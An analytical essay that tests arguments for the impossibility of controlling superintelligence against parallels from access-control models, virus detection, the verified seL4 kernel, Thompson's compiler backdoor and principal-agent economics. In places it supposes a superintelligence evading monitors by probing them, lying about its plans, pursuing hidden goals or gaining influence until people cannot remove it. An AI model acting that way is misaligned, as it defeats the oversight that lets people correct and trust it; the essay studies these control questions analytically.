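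The model is a diagram of dots and arrows. An arrow labelled "read" from Sam to a file means Sam may read the file. A "take" arrow from Sam to something lets him take any right it holds, and a "grant" arrow from Sam to something lets him give it any right he holds. The diagram can otherwise change only when users create new dots or remove their own rights.

Even four rules can combine in unexpected ways. Suppose Joe can read a file and Sam can't. Sam has a grant arrow to Joe, so he can give rights to Joe but cannot take any from him. He can still get to read the file if Joe helps:

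1. Sam creates a folder, with take and grant arrows to it.
2. He gives Joe a grant arrow to the folder.
3. Joe grants the folder his right to read the file.
4. Sam takes that right from the folder.

So rights can pass against the direction of an arrow. For diagrams that contain only users and the file, a theorem covers all such cases. If everyone cooperates, Sam can obtain a right if and only if a chain of take and grant arrows, pointing either way, connects him to people who already have it. A computer can check this by tracing the arrows, without trying sequences of moves.

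Snyder extended the analysis to theft, in which nobody who has the right at the start ever grants it to anyone. Roughly, Sam can steal a right if and only if he can get a take arrow to somebody who has it. Snyder also showed how to calculate the smallest number of users who must conspire for a right to reach Sam.

The drawback is that the rules are crude. A user with a grant arrow can pass on every right he has, and the model gives an administrator no way to limit him to only some of them. *Practical Take-Grant Systems*, a doctoral thesis from Purdue University, adds three extensions to the model, uses the extended model to look for security weaknesses in an existing computer system, and works out how to fix them.

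Some researchers nevertheless came to believe that the safety question was undecidable for every system in which owners decide who may use their files. As late as 2004, two of them gave this as their reason for inventing a new kind of system. Li and Tripunitara, in *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control*, call the belief a myth. They suggest it arose because people equated owner-controlled systems with the much more general model of 1976. To refute it, they give an algorithm that decides the question for Graham and Denning's scheme, which they believe was the first owner-controlled one. That scheme also covers several later ones. The algorithm's running time grows with the cube of the input's size, so a system ten times as large takes about a thousand times as long to check.

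This episode is good evidence for the proves-too-much objection. Specialists wrongly assumed that a theorem about a very general family of systems also held for the useful members of that family, and the mistake lasted for years although anyone could read the theorem. Alfonseca and colleagues don't make quite the same mistake, because they add the assumption that a superintelligence could run any program. But the Graham–Denning scheme shows that a system can be flexible enough to be useful without being flexible enough for the theorem to apply.

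### A virus that consults the scanner

Permissions determine who can open a file, but not what a program does with the access it has. The computer scientist Fred Cohen defined a virus as a program that can infect other programs by changing them to include a possibly modified copy of itself. When someone runs an infected program, the virus runs with that person's permissions and can infect any program they can change.

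In November 1983 Cohen spent eight hours writing what he describes as the first virus, for a seminar on computer security. He then attacked a Unix system five times, with the administrators' consent, and reported in *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) that he had gained every right on the system in less than an hour each time. The administrators then banned further experiments. In 1984 he infected a Univac computer that enforced a military policy, under which information can't flow from people with a high security clearance to people with a lower one. The policy allows information to flow upwards, so the virus spread upwards even though the permissions worked as their designers intended.

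*Cure of Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) had already proved that no program can reliably detect viruses. Suppose a detector, D, correctly determines whether any program is a virus. Someone can then write a program that contains D and runs it on the program's own text. If D outputs "virus", the program infects nothing, so it is not a virus. If D outputs "not a virus", the program infects another program, so it is a virus. Either way, D is wrong. This is Turing's argument about Contrary, with infection in place of halting.

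Watching what programs do doesn't avoid the problem. A compiler, which translates source code into a program a computer can run, can produce a new version of itself. By Cohen's definition this makes it a virus, though a useful one. To distinguish legitimate uses from attacks, a detector would have to examine the compiler's input, where the same contradiction would apply.

But Cohen's theorem rules out only a detector that catches every virus and never raises a false alarm. Like the cautious Control that protected the student's thesis, a detector can still catch every virus if people accept enough false alarms.

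Cohen observed that somebody can write a detector for any particular virus, and a virus that evades any particular detector. His sample virus marked infected files with 1234567 in the first line, so a detector only had to look for that line, but a virus that used 123456 instead would evade it. He therefore proposed that people might accept some false alarms and some misses to catch a large number of viruses. A detector could report any activity that is rare in normal use once it passes a threshold. An attacker who knew the threshold could stay below it, but the virus would then have to spread more slowly. More than thirty years after Cohen's proof, Evans (2017) gives the same advice in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, writing that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless" and that one should aim for methods that work well in practice.

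### How often scanners fail

A modern scanner compares files with descriptions of known malware (harmful software, including viruses) and checks files that don't match for suspicious features. If a program gets past these checks, the scanner monitors its behaviour and may stop it or undo its changes. Many scanners also query the vendor's servers. The vendor can update these quickly, and attackers find them harder to study than software on their own machines.

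AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026) measured how well this works. In March 2026 the organisation, which tests security software independently, tried 20 consumer products on 10,000 recent and widespread pieces of malware. The testers scanned every sample with each product, first offline and then online. They ran whatever the product had not detected, and counted a miss if it failed to prevent or reverse all the changes within a set time. They also tried each product on a collection of clean files. These are the averages and some of the individual results:

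| Product | Detected offline | Detected online | Stopped in the end | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-Secure | 98.6% | 99.1% | 99.98% | 2 | 19 |
| Kaspersky | 92.1% | 97.8% | 99.97% | 3 | 2 |
| Microsoft | 89.2% | 98.1% | 99.93% | 7 | 3 |
| Panda | 56.1% | 88.2% | 99.17% | 83 | 54 |
| Trend Micro | 85.6% | 93.4% | 99.09% | 91 | 8 |
| Average of all 20 | 91.2% | 96.8% | 99.79% | about 21 | 14 |

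Every product missed some malware and raised false alarms. Three of them flagged part of a package for the Opera GX web browser as malware. On average, scanning alone let through about 320 samples in 10,000, even with an internet connection. Also watching programs as they ran reduced this to about 21.

AV-Comparatives' *Details of False Alarms* (2026), an appendix to the test, points out that a high malware score is easy to achieve if one tolerates false alarms. A product can reduce one kind of error by making more of the other, but a better product can make fewer of both. Kaspersky, for example, had fewer misses and fewer false alarms than Panda.

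The test was harder than everyday use in one way, because the testers had removed some of the older samples that every product caught. It was easier in two other ways. The testers stopped collecting samples at the beginning of February and tested the products a month later with the latest updates, so the vendors had had time to react. The samples also could include only malware that somebody had already identified.

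The 99.79% figure is an average over malware that was in circulation, so it doesn't give the chance of stopping a determined attacker, who can keep changing her program and testing it against the scanner until it gets through. Cohen's contradictory program evades detection in a single step, by consulting the detector and then doing the opposite. A superintelligence that wanted to get past a monitor would be far more like this attacker than like a random sample of malware, so the monitor's average score would be a poor guide to how well it would work against the superintelligence.

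Installing a second scanner may not help much either. AVG and Norton use the same detection engine as Avast, and all three had identical scores and the same nine false alarms.

### When a single miss is irreversible

Both sides can find support in this history. Work on permissions and viruses continued despite the theorems, and people control their computers well enough to keep their savings and medical records on them, as one would expect if the objection is right. But Cohen was right that no detector would be perfect, and malware is still common more than forty years later. Anyone who claims that AI control will still have a small failure rate can fairly cite the viruses that scanners miss.

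The theorem doesn't explain that column. Nothing in the test suggests that the missed samples contained a copy of the scanner and did the opposite of what it predicted. Vendors could reduce their misses to zero by blocking everything. They accept some misses because customers would not put up with the false alarms, and AV-Comparatives gives its lowest rating to any product with more than 40 false alarms. This compromise between security and convenience is reasonable as long as people can recover from a miss. A user whose scanner has failed can reinstall the system and restore her files from a backup. Once the vendor has a sample of the malware, an update can protect everybody else.

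Cohen saw that recovery could fail. If a virus waits a long time before it does damage, it will also be in the backups, and the owner may have to throw them away. He compared such a virus to a disease that infects everyone who meets a carrier and causes no symptoms until it kills all its victims at the same moment. Even a week's delay, he thought, would probably leave only a few remote villages alive, and improving the test for the disease after that would not help.

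If one missed action by a superintelligence could be irreversible, then the virus specialists' solution would not work for it. They can tolerate misses because each one does little damage and they learn from it, neither of which would be true of an irreversible miss. Under their theorem, it is still possible to avoid misses by accepting enough false alarms. A company can already do this by allowing its computers to run only approved programs. But the list of approved programs is only as reliable as the people and tools that produce it. Cohen cited a version of the C compiler that secretly added a back door to the program that checks users' passwords, and built the same behavior into new versions of the compiler. He also warned that cautious rules tend to tighten until nobody can share anything. The only policy he considered provably safe was complete isolation, which he thought unacceptable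 to anyone who wanted to benefit from the work of others.

The permission specialists' solution carries over better, because it doesn't rely on recovering from mistakes. They gave up some flexibility to get systems simple enough to check completely. Designers could do the same for some of a superintelligence's actions, such as opening files or sending messages over a network, because they decide which operations exist. But the take-grant model works because its four rules cover every possible change to the diagram, and nobody has a complete list of rules for what can happen when a machine gives people advice.

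## An operating system kernel with a proof of correctness

The take-grant model, which people can check completely, is only a design. In 2009 a group based in Sydney finished a proof about a running program, the seL4 kernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system with unlimited access to the hardware, so one mistake in it can undermine everything else on the computer. seL4 is a good test of Yampolskiy's claim that nobody can verify a superintelligence with certainty, because his argument applies to every program and few programs have been checked so thoroughly.

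### The regress of verifiers

The argument is that every verifier needs a verifier of its own, so checking never yields certainty. Mathematicians check each other's proofs, but they may all overlook the same gap, and Yampolskiy cites an estimate that at least a third of mathematical publications contain errors. A computer program can check proofs without tiring, but it may have bugs. If it verifies itself, a bug could make it wrongly report that it is correct. The chain of verifiers usually ends with a single person, and nobody can verify how that person's mind works.

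Yampolskiy accepts that the argument covers every proof and every program. He extends it to AI by reasoning that an AI can serve as a verifier and nobody can fully verify a verifier, so nobody can fully verify an AI. The same reasoning applies to a pocket calculator, because it can check sums.

The regress rules out certainty, but it doesn't determine how much doubt remains. Suppose a proof contains an error, and each of three people who check it independently has a one in a hundred chance of missing it. The chance that all three miss it is one in a million. Real checkers are less independent, because they may have learned from the same textbook or, like the Avast and Norton virus scanners, share an engine. But a fourth checker with a different background would still help, and the argument sets no lower limit on the doubt.

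The regress also concerns what we know about a program rather than what the program does. If the proof about seL4 is correct, the kernel will never depart from its specification, even though nobody can be absolutely certain of that. So the regress shows that we can't be certain a system will never misbehave, but it gives no reason to think that the system will.

### What the seL4 developers proved

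*seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes a kernel with 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly, a language closer to the machine's own. Gerwin Klein, who led the verification, told the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in a 2014 interview that Linux has a few million lines. seL4 is small because it does only what requires privileged access to the hardware. It divides up memory, decides which program runs next, passes messages between programs and enforces permissions. Ordinary programs that run on top of it handle files, graphics and device drivers.

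The developers wrote three versions of the kernel: a specification, a design and C code. The specification defines what each operation does but not how, the design adds data structures and algorithms, and the C code is what runs. The developers proved that the design matches the specification and that the code matches the design. For two versions to match, every step of the more detailed one must correspond to a step the simpler one permits, and the two must still correspond afterward. If they correspond at the start and every possible step preserves this, they correspond for as long as the kernel runs. The busy beaver collaboration used similar reasoning to show that a machine runs forever without simulating it.

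Most of the work of matching the design to the specification went into proving invariants, which are facts that hold before and after every operation. For example, any reference the kernel might use points to an object of the expected type. The developers proved more than 150 invariants, most of them interrelated, so changing one part of the kernel could break the proof for another part.

Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, calculates that the 200,000 lines of the original proof would make a stack of paper about half a metre high. By the time of Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, the proofs and specifications had grown to 480,000 lines. The paper gives these estimates of the labour:

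| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| General tools and libraries for the proof | 9 |
| Specifications, and the proof that the code meets them | 11.5 |
| Proofs of security properties | 4.1 |
| Proof that the compiled program matches the C code | 2 |

The correctness proof took about nine times as much work as developing the kernel. The developers thought they could prove another kernel correct in six person-years, now that they had the tools.

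This effort produced a proof that the kernel never crashes, never gets stuck in an endless loop and always returns control to the program that called it. One of the security proofs shows that a program running on seL4 can't modify data without authorisation. These results hold for any program run on the kernel, even a buggy or malicious one, because the developers assumed nothing about how such a program would behave.

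This matters for the undecidability proof too. Like the superintelligence that Alfonseca and colleagues imagine, a computer with seL4 can run any program, as far as its memory allows. The developers could prove how the kernel would respond to all those programs without predicting what they would try to do.

Verification also exposed mistakes that testing had missed. Before the developers began verifying the C code in earnest, student projects and work to adapt the kernel to another type of processor had revealed 16 defects in it. Verification revealed another 144. Most were typos, misreadings of the specification or places where somebody had forgotten to update the code, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. For example, one part of the hardware used the code 0xFF to signal that nothing needed attention, but in one place a programmer had checked for zero instead.

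seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since 2009, after more than 15 years of tests and use. The foundation promotes the kernel, so it has an interest in saying so, but the claim would be easy to refute with a single example. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Yampolskiy described controlling a superintelligence as creating the most complex software ever, on the first try, with zero bugs for a hundred years or more. seL4 is far from the most complex software ever. Still, it suggests that people can write a small program that has no bugs relative to its specification. Proof is also well suited to cases where there is no second chance, because developers can use it to find mistakes before they run the program.

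### What they assumed

Klein and colleagues wrote in 2009 that "verification can never be absolute". They assumed that the hardware, the compiler, the assembly code and about 1,200 lines of kernel startup code were correct.

seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* gives a current list. The compiler is no longer on it for some types of processor, but the hardware is, and so are devices that can write to memory without going through the processor. The proof that secrets don't leak ignores timing, so one program might still learn something about another by measuring how long operations take. If a cosmic ray flips a bit in memory, the proof doesn't apply.

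The foundation also lists the assumptions that the axioms of the logic are consistent and that Isabelle, the program that checked the proof, checked it correctly. Isabelle's designers made the part that users have to trust as small as possible, and a separate small program can recheck Isabelle's proofs. The foundation advises anyone worried about the proof to worry instead about the hardware and the unverified code.

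Experience supports this advice. The developers have found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel, but none in the verified code. If Isabelle had wrongly accepted part of the proof, defects could have turned up in the verified code too. Yampolskiy's regress is entirely about checking the checker, which has so far been the least troublesome part of the project. Yampolskiy and the foundation both quote Einstein's remark that mathematics is certain only as long as it doesn't refer to reality, but Yampolskiy uses it as evidence of a fundamental limit and the foundation uses it as advice about where to look for faults.

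The specification might also be wrong. Klein and colleagues agree with the cynic's view that their proof shows only that the code has the same bugs as the specification, but they say the specification is easier to think about and a third of the length of the code when both are in the same notation. In MIRI's *Johann Schumann on high-assurance systems* (2014), however, Schumann, a specialist in such systems, expects a specification for any reasonably complex software to contain at least as many bugs as the code. He recommends combining proof with testing and with monitoring while the program runs. The seL4 developers still test their verified code, partly to find out whether the specification describes what they wanted.

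### An older dispute

Long before seL4, computer scientists argued about whether anyone could verify a real program. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis claimed that a written proof doesn't convince mathematicians until they have explained the theorem to each other, simplified it, generalised it and used it in other work. They argued that proofs about programs are too long and dull for anyone to do this, so nobody would have good reason to believe them. Lipton was not hostile to proofs about computers in general, as he had helped create the take-grant model three years earlier.

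They were right that nobody would read such proofs for pleasure. But Isabelle checks every step of the seL4 proof, so people don't have to read all 200,000 lines and can focus on the specification and the list of assumptions, which are short enough to discuss.

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis also objected that real programs keep changing, and the seL4 developers' experience partly supports this. They could re-verify small optimisations with little effort. When they added single-use permissions to reply to a message, they changed less than 5% of the code, but repairing the proof took about a person-year, or 17% of the original effort. Developers who replaced an AI model every few months would need a method that took much less work.

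The philosopher James Fetzer made a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He distinguished a program as an abstract object, like an equation, from the same program running on a physical machine. We can prove things about the abstract object, but the machine may overheat or have a faulty chip, so we can learn how it will behave only by observing it. Yampolskiy cites Fetzer's question of how we verify the verifiers as an early statement of the regress.

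Many computer scientists were furious. Ten specialists protested in a joint letter that Fetzer had misrepresented their aims, and others replied that everybody in the field already knew that a proof applies to a model of the machine. Some did write as though a proof applied to the machine itself. In *Correct OS kernel?*, Klein explains verification by saying that programs are "just mathematics in the end", the kind of statement Fetzer was attacking. But Klein concedes Fetzer's point in his list of assumptions, and he told MIRI that even a perfect system could fail if someone dropped it into a volcano.

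Yampolskiy has had a similar reception. On the podcast The Great Simplification in September 2026, he said that some people in his profession respond to his work by saying that it is obviously true and that everyone knows there is no safe software. He treats this response as agreement, but it is also a short version of the proves-too-much objection. To answer it, he needs a relevant difference between superintelligence and ordinary software. Later in the conversation, when discussing people instead of software, he said that a superintelligence would be far more powerful than those trying to control it, but that difference is not part of the regress of verifiers.

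Yampolskiy considers the tic-tac-toe program fully controllable. He also allows that controlling deterministic systems, which always respond to the same input in the same way, is "a much easier and theoretically solvable problem". The two concessions are equally hard to reconcile with the regress.

A tic-tac-toe program is easy to verify because the game has only 5,478 legal positions and its rules define exactly what the program may do. Determinism doesn't separate the easy cases from the hard ones. A trained neural network also gives the same output for the same input if its random choices are fixed, and that doesn't make it easy to verify.

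### Trusting the compiler

In his work on viruses, Cohen mentioned a compiler that hid a back door in the password program. The example comes from a 1984 lecture by Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix. The compiler also put the trick into every new version of itself, so Thompson could delete it from the compiler's source code and it would survive in the compiled version. Someone who read every line of source code for both programs would find nothing wrong. Thompson concluded that you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself.

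The compiler is a concrete case of the regress of verifiers. A proof about C code guarantees little about the compiled program if the compiler adds something that isn't in the C code.

David A. Wheeler, a computer security researcher, later developed a practical way to detect Thompson's trick, which he called diverse double-compiling. Suppose we suspect compiler A and have its source code. We compile that source code with an unrelated compiler, B. This produces a new compiler that should behave as A's source code specifies, though it won't be identical to A, because B translates code differently. We then use the new compiler to compile A's source code again. If A contains nothing that its source code doesn't, this second result should be identical to A, bit for bit. If A contains Thompson's trick and B does not, the two will differ.

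The seL4 developers went further and removed the need to trust the compiler. They built tools that compare the compiled kernel with the C code and prove that the two behave alike. This removes the risk of a buggy or compromised compiler only if the tools are sound. A post on the blog microkerneldude claims that the risk is completely gone, but the seL4 Foundation admits that some of the tools offer less assurance than Isabelle. The comparison found no compiler errors, only some small disagreements about what the C code meant.

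Both answers still leave a verifier that itself needs verifying. But each forces an attacker to corrupt several unrelated things in compatible ways, which is too difficult for almost anyone. Wheeler's method could fail if the same superintelligence had written both compilers. This is a real difference between AI and ordinary attackers, but people can reduce the risk by keeping an old compiler that no AI has touched.

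### No specification of "harmless"

More importantly, nobody has a specification of "harmless" for trained neural networks that is comparable to the seL4 specification. Its developers defined what the seL4 specification covers, which is memory, messages and permissions inside the computer. A specification of "harmless" would require an exact description of the world, as in the epidemic example, and a definition of which effects count as harm. *Groundwork for AGI safety engineering* adds that people will want to use a general AI in an ever wider range of environments, which makes it hard to write valid requirements for it.

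The internals of a neural network also make it hard to verify. The seL4 developers wrote the kernel with the proof in mind, and Klein told MIRI that verifying code not designed for verification would cost far more. The numbers in a neural network are set by training, not designed one by one, and their individual purposes are mostly unknown. Galois, a company that specialises in formal verification, acknowledges on its page *Formal methods + AI* that the vast majority of machine learning models don't lend themselves to it.

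Researchers can verify a neural network if it is small and they can state exactly what to prove. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues studied networks of 300 artificial neurons each, from a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones. They proved, for instance, that when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within certain ranges of distance and speed, the networks never advise that there is no conflict. They could state this property exactly because five numbers describe the situation: a distance, two angles and two speeds. No such short list of numbers could describe the situation of a person who asks a chatbot about her medication.

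The missing specification is therefore a relevant difference between a superintelligence and seL4. It explains why nobody can do for an AI what Klein's group did for a kernel, and it would remain a problem even if every verifier were infallible. But most other software lacks an exact specification too. Yampolskiy himself notes that developers release most programs without trying to verify them formally. Nobody has an exact specification of a harmless word processor, for example, and its users rely on tests, updates and complaints instead.

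Developers can also prove something narrower than harmlessness. An AI running on seL4 as an untrusted program could not alter another program's data without permission, if the assumptions about the hardware held. Klein described another arrangement to MIRI, in which a complicated controller flies a drone while a much simpler one checks only whether the drone is within safe limits. If it isn't, the simple controller takes over and lands the drone or flies it home. Engineers can verify the simple controller without understanding the complicated one. This works for a drone because safe limits can be expressed as heights and distances, and landing is usually safe.

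### Provably safe systems

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro propose that people write specifications and let powerful AI systems find programs that meet them. The AI would have to supply a proof with each program, and computers would run only programs with valid proofs. An AI could also extract anything useful that a neural network had learned and rewrite it as ordinary code that is easier to verify.

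The proposal makes good use of the fact that a short program can mechanically check a proof, even though finding the proof may take enormous skill. People could therefore use a superintelligence's work without trusting the superintelligence. However clever it was, it could not write a valid proof of a false statement unless the logic was inconsistent. It could still exploit a bug in the checker, so the regress remains, but it now concerns a program short enough for many people to examine, which is a much smaller worry than an unexamined superintelligence.

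AI systems are already reducing the labour of verification. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025), Sergiu Bursuc, Tegmark and colleagues gave existing language models formal specifications and asked them to write programs and prove that the programs met the specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in automatic verifier, and on 27% in Lean, where they had to supply more of the proof. These tasks were much smaller than an operating system kernel, and the specifications were already written.

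Critics of the proposal focus on specifications for the world outside the computer. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker discusses the idea of requiring companies to prove that any DNA they make is safe for humans. He compares this to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because biologists don't even know what much of our own genetic material does. He broadly supports using AI to write verified software, where people can specify what they want.

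Proofs seem able to cover the compilers, kernels and permission systems around a superintelligence, but not its advice or scientific work until somebody can state what would make these harmless. AI may make proofs about the surrounding systems easier to produce.

Yampolskiy's 2016 paper and *On Controllability of AI* (2020), a preprint of his controllability paper, both cite Klein's remark that if a system can have truly unexpected behaviour, then by definition nobody can verify that it is safe. Taken literally, the remark is too strong, since Klein's own kernel runs programs whose behaviour nobody expects. Just before it in the interview, Klein had said that systems that do their own reasoning "could still be made safe" if one could show that the reasoning was sound and explore where it might lead. Yampolskiy leaves out the sentence that followed the remark, in which Klein said we would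 have to deal with truly unpredictable systems more like people than like machines.

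## A human employee

Klein advises dealing with truly unpredictable systems more like people than like machines, which assumes that people can manage others they cannot predict. Employers do this every day, so an employee is a natural parallel case for the proof in *Unpredictability of AI*, which is short enough to check line by line.

### The proof, with a tax adviser in it

Yampolskiy argues by contradiction:

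1. Suppose a person can accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence.
2. Then she can make the same decisions herself.
3. So she is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so this is a contradiction.
5. So nobody can accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence.

These steps require only that one party is smarter than the other. Suppose a baker hires a tax adviser who is better at tax than he is. If he could predict every decision she would make about his tax return, he could make those decisions himself and would be as good at tax as she is. Since he is not as good, he can't predict all her decisions.

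The conclusion is true in both cases, and it worries nobody. If the baker could predict all of his adviser's decisions, he wouldn't need to pay her. So someone can accept that a superintelligence would be unpredictable and still use the proves-too-much objection against the inference that people therefore could not control it.

The second step of the proof is also open to doubt, because the baker can predict a decision by asking about it. If his adviser tells him on Monday that she will write off the old oven over five years, he can predict what she will do on Tuesday without getting any better at tax. The proof holds only if the predictor has to work out each decision himself. A superintelligence that honestly announced its plans would be predictable to anyone who could understand the announcement. It might lie, but whether it would depends on what it wants, which the proof doesn't cover.

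Even when the proof works, it shows only that some decisions are unpredictable. A chess pupil can still be fairly sure that a master will recapture after losing a queen. Yampolskiy suggests using the difference in intelligence to estimate how surprising an agent's decisions will be, but he offers this as a rule of thumb, without a derivation. An agent can also be unpredictable without being smarter than the person trying to predict it, as when a baker can't tell which mornings his apprentice will be late.

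### Acts and outcomes

The idea behind the proof predates it by years. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge wrote in 1993 that writers who tried to imagine the far future felt "an opaque wall" across it, because they could not write convincingly about minds greater than their own. Researchers later used the name Vinge's Principle for the claim that a less intelligent agent can't accurately predict all the decisions of a more intelligent one. So anyone who designs an agent smarter than themselves has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the agent will do. Employers are in this position whenever they hire a specialist, because they have to decide from her references and an interview before they see how she works.

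They can do this because outcomes are often easier to predict than acts, as with Deep Blue. Yudkowsky has made this point since 2008. *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website for his and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that when a chess program as strong as Stockfish 17 makes a strange-looking move, we should conclude that we have missed something about the position. The baker can't predict which allowances his adviser will claim, but he expects the return to be on time and the bill to be about as low as the law permits.

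This kind of prediction depends on knowing what the agent is trying to achieve. If the adviser were secretly working for a rival bakery, her skill would make the baker's forecast less accurate. A predictable outcome can also be a bad one, as it is for Stockfish's opponents. *If Anyone Builds It* presents this predictability as a warning, since a smarter AI would be more likely to get whatever it was aiming for.

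Yampolskiy also worries that most paths to a desirable result are undesirable. This is true of tax too, since the adviser could get the baker the lowest bill by forging invoices. The baker doesn't need to predict whether the adviser will think of this, because the law forbids it, the tax office can inspect the accounts, and the adviser's professional body can expel her.

In his interview on The Great Simplification, Yampolskiy put the worry in terms of testing. If a program books flights, its developers can check that it never chooses one that leaves after the traveller has to arrive. Developers can't list such checks for a system that does new physics, because they don't know what it will invent. But a drug company doesn't know what its research chemists will invent either. It tests each new compound on cells, then animals, then a few volunteers, and only then many patients. The company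 has to control only what leaves the laboratory, and this works fairly well because the chemists can't put a compound on sale by themselves and a drug's harm usually appears in a few people before it reaches millions.

### An employee who wants to prove her manager wrong

Philosophers were debating whether people are unpredictable in principle long before anyone asked the same question about superintelligence. Michael Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, used the term "contrapredictive" for people who want to falsify any prediction about themselves. They don't have to hear the prediction if they can infer it. For example, a driver who is refused insurance because of his terrible record can infer that the insurer expects another crash, and may drive more carefully to prove the insurer wrong.

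Take a clerk who can hand in a report on Thursday or on Friday, and a manager who wants to predict which. Scriven sets three conditions:

- The clerk is able to do either, and chooses rationally.
- She cares more about proving the manager wrong than about which day it is.
- She knows all the information he is using, and can work out what it implies before she has to choose.

If the information implies that the clerk will choose Thursday, she works this out and chooses Friday. So the information can't imply a correct prediction, even if the manager keeps his prediction to himself. The clerk does what the program Contrary does in Turing's proof, and Scriven observed that one could easily program a computer to be contrapredictive. He compared his result to Gödel's. The manager can always learn more about the clerk, but if she learns it too, there will be new choices he can't predict.

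David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson (1966), in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, replied that Scriven's argument assumes, without stating or defending it, that the manager and the clerk can both do enough calculation at the same time. The manager must work out the result of the clerk's calculations to predict her, and she must work out the result of his to escape prediction. Since each one's calculations are about the other's, how much calculation each needs depends on how much the other does.

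Suppose the manager needs to do more steps of calculation than the clerk to predict her choice, and she needs to do more than he does to escape his prediction. If he can do 1,000 steps and she can do 900, he finishes his prediction, and she has to choose before she has discovered what it is. If the numbers are reversed, she escapes. For every clerk there could be a manager who can predict her, and for every manager there could be a clerk who can escape him. It doesn't follow that some clerk could escape every possible manager, just as every number has a larger one, but no number is larger than all the others. Lewis and Richardson also considered a clerk with no limit on her calculations. They showed that, unless the hidden premise is true after all, she would have to be able to calculate for ever, which they thought impossible even in principle.

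Their reply seems right, and it makes the contest depend on who can calculate more. A clerk and her manager are roughly equal in this respect, but a superintelligence could presumably calculate far more than we could. That difference matters only if the superintelligence wants to defeat our predictions. Scriven granted that his theorem doesn't apply to a rational, benevolent man, whose behaviour one can predict even if he knows the prediction.

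Scriven also pointed out that vaguer predictions are safer. If the clerk picks at random from twenty options, a forecast that she won't pick the last one has a 95% chance of being right. He thought psychologists would learn more from knowing the range of a person's options than from looking for exact laws of behaviour. Employers apply the same idea when they limit what their staff can do. For example, a bank doesn't need to predict whether a cashier wants to open the vault if it doesn't give her the key.

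The method fails if the employer has overlooked an option. In one of Scriven's examples, from the Cold War, the United States has enough defensive missiles to give one city a 75% chance of surviving an attack. If the Soviet Union is choosing between New York and Los Angeles, the defenders have to guess which to protect, so their chance of success is 37.5%. If three more cities become possible targets, it falls to 15%. Defenders who didn't know about the extra cities would overestimate their chance of success.

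### Paying for effort that nobody can see

Employers also can't write down everything an employee should do. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) points out that contracts between people are usually, and perhaps necessarily, incomplete. A contract to supply peas may not mention what happens if the peas are rotten. The paper proposes that AI researchers learn from the economists and lawyers who study how people manage with such contracts.

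Economists call the person who delegates a task the principal and the person who carries it out the agent. Suppose an employer has hired a sales representative to win one large order. Her chance of winning it is 0.8 if she prepares thoroughly and 0.4 if she doesn't. Preparation is tedious, and she would want £10,000 to make up for it. The employer can see whether she wins the order but not whether she prepares.

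If he pays her only a fixed salary, she has no financial reason to prepare. If he adds a bonus *b* for winning the order, preparing is worth 0.8*b* − 10 to her and not preparing is worth 0.4*b*. Preparing is at least as good when 0.4*b* is at least 10, which means that the bonus must be at least 25. If the order is worth 100 to the employer, the possible arrangements compare as follows, leaving out the salary:

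| Arrangement | Chance of winning the order | Employer's average gain | Rep's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary only | 0.4 | 40 | 0 |
| Bonus of 25 for winning the order | 0.8 | 60 | 10 |
| Payment of 10 for preparing, if the employer could see it | 0.8 | 70 | 0 |

The bonus makes the employer better off by 20, although he still can't see what the rep is doing. He would gain another 10 if he could watch her. Economists call the 10 that goes to the rep an agency rent. He might get it back by offering a lower salary, if enough other people wanted the job.

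So the employer has a fair amount of control over someone whom he can neither predict nor inspect. But the example presupposes a good deal:

- The rep wants the money, and would still want it if she had already earned plenty.
- The employer can tell whether she has won the order.
- She believes that he will pay, perhaps because a court would make him.
- He knows roughly what she could do to get the bonus.
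- She can't simply take the money, or she would face punishment if she did.

The last two matter most. Suppose the rep realises that she can forge a customer's signature at a cost of 2. Forgery brings her 25 − 2 = 23 and honest preparation brings her 10, so the bonus meant to make her work now gives her a reason to cheat. Now suppose that auditors catch half of all forgeries, and that a caught forger loses the bonus and suffers a penalty worth 10. Forgery then brings her 12.5 − 2 − 5 = 5.5 on average, so honest preparation is the better choice again. This works only if the auditors can recognise a forgery and the rep minds the penalty.

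### Are cleverer agents harder to control?

The economist Robin Hanson (2019), in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, used research on principals and agents to criticise a scenario by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In that scenario, AI systems become very good at pursuing easily measured goals, such as profit, and some gradually gain influence until people can no longer remove them. Hanson replied that economists have found many things that make agents harder to manage, such as hidden actions, noisy results and easy coordination between agents, but that greater intelligence is not one of them. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents, yet agency rents tend to be modest. He doubts that a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs agents to run the kingdom would be worse off, on average, with smarter ones.

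The sales example partly supports him. If a cleverer rep could raise the chance of success to 0.9 by preparing, a bonus of 20 would be enough, and her agency rent would fall from 10 to 8. But she would also be more likely to think of forging the signature.

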